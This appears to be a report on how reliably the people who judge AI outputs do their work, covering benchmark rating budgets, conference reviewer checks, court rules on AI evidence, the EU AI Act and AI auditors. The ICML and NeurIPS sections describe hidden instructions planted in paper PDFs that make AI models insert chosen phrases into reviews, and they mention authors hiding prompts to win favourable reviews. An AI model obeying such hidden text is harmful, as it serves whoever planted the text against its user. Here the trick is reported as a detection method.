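| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), two of the Google researchers, conclude in their summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. The first conclusion holds for measuring the spread of opinion, but for majority-vote accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best on most of the datasets.

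The total-variation column also shows why nobody should copy these numbers directly. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. This works in the simulation because it draws all items from one distribution, which for the tweets makes them nearly identical. A real benchmark with eight comments would miss most kinds of toxic comment. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test their results by collecting new ratings.

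The 1,000 figure also assumes a fairly large difference between the two systems, and detecting a smaller difference takes more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), an earlier simulation, found that even with 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

The 2025 simulation also did not allow for the same person rating many items. A strict rater's 20 verdicts all lean the same way, so they carry less information than 20 verdicts from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by resampling real ratings. On the toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the total number of ratings needed with majority-vote accuracy as the measure rose from 500 to 2,500 once the analysis accounted for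 who rated each comment. With another measure of the spread of opinion, the total rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20.

The recommended rating budget can change a lot with the method. For majority-vote accuracy on the chatbot safety data, the first paper's budget was 1,000 ratings with one per conversation, and the follow-up's was 5,000 with 40 per conversation. An organisation would do better to run a pilot with several raters per item, estimate its own item and noise variances, and calculate the budget from those.

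The Open Proof Corpus graded most proofs only once, which makes sense for comparing AI systems. It had only 13 judges, but it assigned them whole problems, and most problems had proofs from five systems. A strict judge would therefore probably have marked down all five proofs, with little effect on the order of the systems.

### Settling disagreements

For questions with a correct answer, the simplest rule is a majority vote. If each judge is wrong on 5 percent of proofs and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is wrong on 0.7 percent. When two judges agree, a third vote can't change the result, so an organisation can ask two judges first and bring in a third only when they disagree. This takes 2.1 gradings per proof on average instead of 3.

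Even so, it takes about 26 extra gradings to correct one label. That much work is hard to justify for a rough comparison of AI systems but may be well worth doing for an answer key that developers will use for years. If two judges tend to overlook the same errors, skipping the third grading when they agree leaves those errors uncorrected.

An expert adjudicator can read both judges' reasons and check the disputed step rather than just cast a third vote. This is how the coordinator learned that most disagreements came from overlooked errors. But reading the reasons first may anchor her on the more confident judge's view. If the organisation keeps only her verdict, later users won't know that two qualified people disagreed.

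A majority vote discards even more information when people disagree about values. It gives a chatbot answer that 51 percent of raters call harmful the same label as one that 98 percent call harmful. Keeping all the ratings preserves this difference, but it also preserves careless ratings, which the organisation cannot tell apart from minority opinions unless it has asked the same people to rate the same answers again.

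*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends keeping the spread of ratings for subjective questions and sending disputes about checkable or dangerous errors, such as a drug that a patient mustn't take, to an expert. This is sensible, and an organisation can do both by publishing a final verdict for each item alongside the individual ratings, so that people with different questions can combine the ratings differently.

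### Pay and working conditions

How evaluators are paid can affect the quality of their work. Those paid a fixed sum per item earn more by working faster, while those paid by the hour have less reason to hurry but also less reason to finish. A bonus for agreeing with other evaluators discourages people from reporting errors they think everyone else has missed, whereas a bonus for correct verdicts on items with known answers rewards them for finding such errors.

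Wen and colleagues and METR both paid evaluators more for better work, but neither study compared its pay scheme with another, so their results don't show how much the extra pay helped. An organisation could test this by randomly assigning evaluators to different pay schemes and comparing their error rates on items with known answers and the time they took.

Dekoninck and colleagues don't say whether they paid their judges. They made the coordinator responsible for keeping the judges motivated, gave the judges a shared channel for questions and improved the grading website in response to their complaints. They name 11 dataset contributors, presumably judges, in the paper but identify judges only by number in the dataset, which credits people for their work without publicly attaching their names to their mistakes. The paper doesn't report error rates for individual judges, so a reader can't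 tell whether the estimated 5 percent of wrong verdicts came evenly from all 13 or mostly from two or three.

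## Rules and oversight for evaluators

Whoever hires evaluators can decide how to check them, but referees, people who write evidence reviews, jurors and auditors also work under rules set by others. Most of these rules cover who may judge, what they must disclose and what happens if they break the rules. Rule-makers have paid much less attention to how often evaluators are wrong, and when they do ask for an error rate, it is usually the AI system's.

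### Conferences that catch reviewers using AI

In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of AI language models. Policy A banned them, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and to polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they then checked whether these reviewers followed it.

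The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told any AI model to include both phrases in its review. A human reader wouldn't normally see the instruction, but a chatbot would, and in tests most models followed it more than 80 percent of the time. Someone then read every flagged review to rule out reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were only mentioning it.

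There are about 14 billion possible pairs of phrases, so a reviewer who didn't use AI would almost never write the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. AI-text detectors rely on the wording of a text, so they may wrongly flag someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. ICML's check avoids this problem because it looks for phrases drawn at random.

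The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, and ICML deleted those reviews. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having papers considered, and ICML rejected those 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. ICML removed these reviewers from the pool and deleted all of their reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, but the check didn't cover Policy B reviews, so the share among Policy A reviews must be larger. The true number of violations is probably also higher, because the check misses anyone who rewrites the chatbot's text or removes the instruction, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Missed violations also weaken the penalty for repeat offenders. If a reviewer used a chatbot for all four of her reviews and the check had a 50 percent chance of catching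 each one, it would flag more than half of them only 31 percent of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues stress that they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. A reviewer who read a paper closely and had a chatbot polish her English broke Policy A but would have complied with Policy B. Deleting the 795 reviews enforced a promise, but nobody knows whether it made the conference's verdicts more accurate. The 497 papers were rejected for a reason unrelated to their quality, and some of their authors may have had nothing to do with the offending review.

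ICML's statement gives an error rate for the detector but none for the reviewers. The conference could estimate one with known-answer items. If 800 reviewers (about the number of reviews ICML deleted) each received a different paper with a known serious flaw, the margin of error on the share who missed the flaw would be about 3.5 percentage points. The result would describe the conference as a whole but would be almost no help in judging any one reviewer. Reviewers might also resent spending hours on a planted paper.

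### Objections to hidden prompts

NeurIPS bans its 2026 reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The conference's organisers also hid instructions in papers telling AI models to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper" (The Transmitter, 2026).

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made some of these instructions visible. He assumed that the authors had planted them and at first rejected the paper, but he changed his mind after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide prompts to win favourable reviews, and ICML lists prompt injection among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections". Still, a check on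 reviewers nearly caused a false rejection. The NeurIPS organisers tell reviewers who contact them not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't contact them could still lower its score.

Auer also objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks hidden prompts don't address the larger problems of peer review, and that reviewers get too much of the blame because their failures are the most visible. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's check, replies that the method is feasible and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-written reviews. His claim about support is an impression, not a survey result. He and Atito could both be right, since a check can catch the laziest reviewers without making the others more accurate.

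Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If NeurIPS used the same phrases throughout, ICML's very low false-alarm rate wouldn't apply, because people also write "the claims of the paper". The organisers won't discuss the details because that would make the check less effective, so outsiders can't work out how often it wrongly flags reviewers.

To check authors in its position-paper track, NeurIPS instead used the AI-text detector Pangram. It announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4 percent) and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. Here too, the organisers tested the software before relying on it, running several analyses to see whether it would produce many false positives. Conferences don't normally test the accuracy of their reviewers in advance.

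ICLR's rules for 2026 come closer to penalising bad judgement. Reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model, and ICLR held them responsible for falsehoods that the model introduced. If they broke confidentiality by using one, the conference could reject all their own submissions. ICLR banned false or misleading claims whether or not a reviewer used AI, so the ban also covered human mistakes. But the conference can act on a false claim only if someone notices it, and the rule doesn't address reviewers overlooking errors, which was the more common failure in the *BMJ* tests.

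### Who answers for an AI-assisted evidence review

In evidence synthesis, the RAISE guidance on responsible AI use and a 2025 joint position statement from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence hold authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. Authors should oversee the AI and report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible.

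Holding authors responsible for the AI's work gives them a reason to check it, but it doesn't show how well they checked. For example, a reader who learns that two people verified the AI's screening decisions still doesn't know how many eligible studies those two people would have missed.

Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, point out that the standard tools for appraising reviews cover general matters, such as whether two people did the work in duplicate, but not which AI model the review team used, how they prompted it or who checked its output. A review could therefore get credit for duplicate screening even if both screeners followed the same AI suggestions and might have made the same mistakes.

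Jay and colleagues propose an index that scores how fully authors disclose their use of AI. It has six parts.

| Part of the index | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Tool | Which system or model they used |
| Version | Its version number or date |
| Stage | Every step to which AI contributed |
| Settings | Prompts, thresholds and other settings |
| Human oversight | How people checked the output, and how much of it |
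| Data and ethics | Safeguards for data, and ethical considerations |

With these details, another team could test the same tool on studies whose eligibility is already known. The index gives credit for describing human oversight, even if that oversight worked poorly. A report that one student checked a tenth of the decisions meets the requirement as fully as a report of a thorough check by two experts.

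The researchers also plan to compare the quality of AI-assisted and traditional reviews, matching each AI-assisted review with two others on a similar subject. They will score each review from 0 to 13 with a modified version of AMSTAR 2, a common appraisal tool. Final analyses are due by April 2027. In part of the project, they will compare AI outputs with those of human reviewers on the same tasks.

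The comparison depends on authors disclosing their use of AI, since a review that used it secretly counts as traditional. Jay and colleagues expect such errors to make the two groups look more alike, but they don't discuss that this would also make their test easier to pass. AI-assisted reviews pass if they are no worse than the others by more than a set margin. Suppose they really score 1.2 points lower and the margin is 1 point. If a fifth of the "traditional" reviews had secretly used AI, the observed difference would shrink to 0.96 points, which is within the margin.

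### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires a judge to check that an expert's testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The judge can also examine the expert's use of an AI system. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the software but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output.

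According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the judges and lawyers on the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026. The department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The American Association for Justice feared that a rule on "machine-generated" evidence would also cover routine items such as location data and surveillance footage, and other critics worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

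In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal and decided not to advance it. The new text, given in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers only "artificial intelligence" and would require the party offering the evidence to warn the other side. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

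At another meeting in October, expert panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project by 3 November. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest effective date for any version more than three years away.

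Judges can still reject AI-assisted testimony under the existing rules. The May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) include the case of an expert who checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had asked it. A New York court ran its own small test-retest check of Copilot and found that the same prompt gave a different value each time. The expert had missed this problem, and the court did not trust his calculations.

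The draft of Rule 707 covers accuracy more fully than the conference rules do. According to a note to the draft, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether evaluators independent of its developer have examined it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output unless an expert can show, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low.

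That error rate covers only the AI system, but the evidence often depends on a person's judgment as well. Suppose a facial recognition system includes the right person among its ten best matches 95 percent of the time, and a police officer then picks the right one from those ten 80 percent of the time. The identification is right in only 76 percent of cases, although testing the software alone would give a figure of 95 percent. Because the draft note refers to conditions similar to the case, a careful judge might demand validation of the whole procedure, including the officer's choice, but the text doesn't say this explicitly.

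An evaluator's bad work can have legal consequences later. The committee's papers also describe a facial recognition match involving officers who hadn't been trained to use the software. The court allowed a failure-to-train claim against their department to go ahead. Such a claim can compensate someone who was wrongly identified, but only after the harm is done, and only if they learn how the identification was made.

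### Telling jurors how to weigh AI evidence

Once a judge admits AI output, the jury decides how much to believe it. The opposing party can cross-examine a human expert but not a machine. The committee worries that this will make AI evidence harder to challenge, and its draft note suggests that judges warn jurors.

A November 2025 version of the suggested warning would have told jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable, "or unreliable", because a machine produced it. Furman's May 2026 text leaves out "or unreliable", so it warns only against trusting the machine too much. That makes sense if jurors tend to do so, but the draft note cites no experiment showing that they do. Many of the readers in the label experiments rated content lower when they thought AI had made it.

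Even if jurors are too trusting, a one-sided warning could do harm, because it may make them stricter towards all AI evidence without helping them tell correct output from wrong output. The warning in this hypothetical example has almost exactly that effect.

| | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors who believe a correct AI report | 80% | 65% |
| Jurors who believe a wrong AI report | 50% | 32% |
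| Jurors who are right, if half of the reports are correct | 65% | 66.5% |
| Jurors who are right, if 90 percent are correct | 77% | 65% |

The warning helps slightly if half of the reports are correct, but it makes jurors wrong more often if 90 percent are. The last row matters most for Rule 707, because jurors would see only reports that a judge had already found reliable. The better judges are at excluding bad AI evidence, the more harm it can do to make jurors more suspicious. A warning might still be justified in criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

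Researchers could test this by showing mock jurors AI reports, some known to be correct and others known to be wrong. They would randomly assign each juror to receive the one-sided warning, the two-sided warning or no warning. A fourth group could watch a cross-examined expert present the same findings. This would show whether losing cross-examination makes jurors worse at spotting errors, which is the assumption behind the warning.

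Surveys of judges can't settle how often deepfakes (AI-made fake recordings and images) reach court. The committee has held back a separate rule on them partly because few judges had encountered one. Baker Botts puts the number at 15 of 931 judges surveyed. That figure counts only cases in which somebody challenged the evidence, so it misses any fake convincing enough to fool both sides and the judge.

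### Declarations about AI in other courts

Courts in England and Canada have focused on disclosure. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), the Civil Justice Council in London recommended in November 2026 that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their written statements. The aim is to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. The declaration also covers unintentional changes, so a witness could sign a false one in good faith if she didn't notice that a writing tool had altered her meaning.

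Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose which AI system produced their evidence, how it was trained and what prompts they used. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the proposal had gone to the province's Attorney General for approval. The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that existing rules could cover such evidence. Disclosing prompts is useful because the other side can run them again, as the New York court did with Copilot. Stating only that a party used AI gives a judge much less to check and may lower the judge's opinion of sound evidence.

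### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. It must also enable them to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

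These duties were delayed and will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still approve wrong recommendations, especially if she has only 30 seconds for each. An employer could test her by mixing in recommendations it knows to be right or wrong and counting how many of each she overrules. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for them.

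The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check probably adds less protection than it seems to, because if the system wrongly picks out someone who closely resembles the suspect, both people are likely to make the same mistake.

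### Auditors who are independent and auditors who are right

Rules for auditors of AI developers address a different worry, that developers will choose or pressure their auditors. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 audits of AI developers starting in 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

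An auditor who doesn't depend on the developer has less reason to be biased in its favor, but independence doesn't make her better at finding faults. Suppose an AI system has 100 serious faults. An auditor who wants to please the developer finds 80 and reports only 60 of them. An independent auditor finds 50 and reports them all. The first auditor's report is less honest, but it lists ten more faults.

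Embedding evaluators inside a company might improve both reports, because evaluators who can see training records and internal tests have more chances to find faults. It could also make them reluctant to anger the colleagues they depend on for access. The pledges therefore need to protect evaluators who publish unwelcome findings.

Measuring auditors' accuracy would again require test items with known answers, in this case AI systems with planted faults. If an auditor found 16 of 20 planted faults, her estimated detection rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 58 to 92 percent. The test should also include systems that have passed a very thorough examination, to detect false alarms. Auditors could share the cost by using the same test systems, provided the answers stayed secret, and a public register could list the results next to their names.
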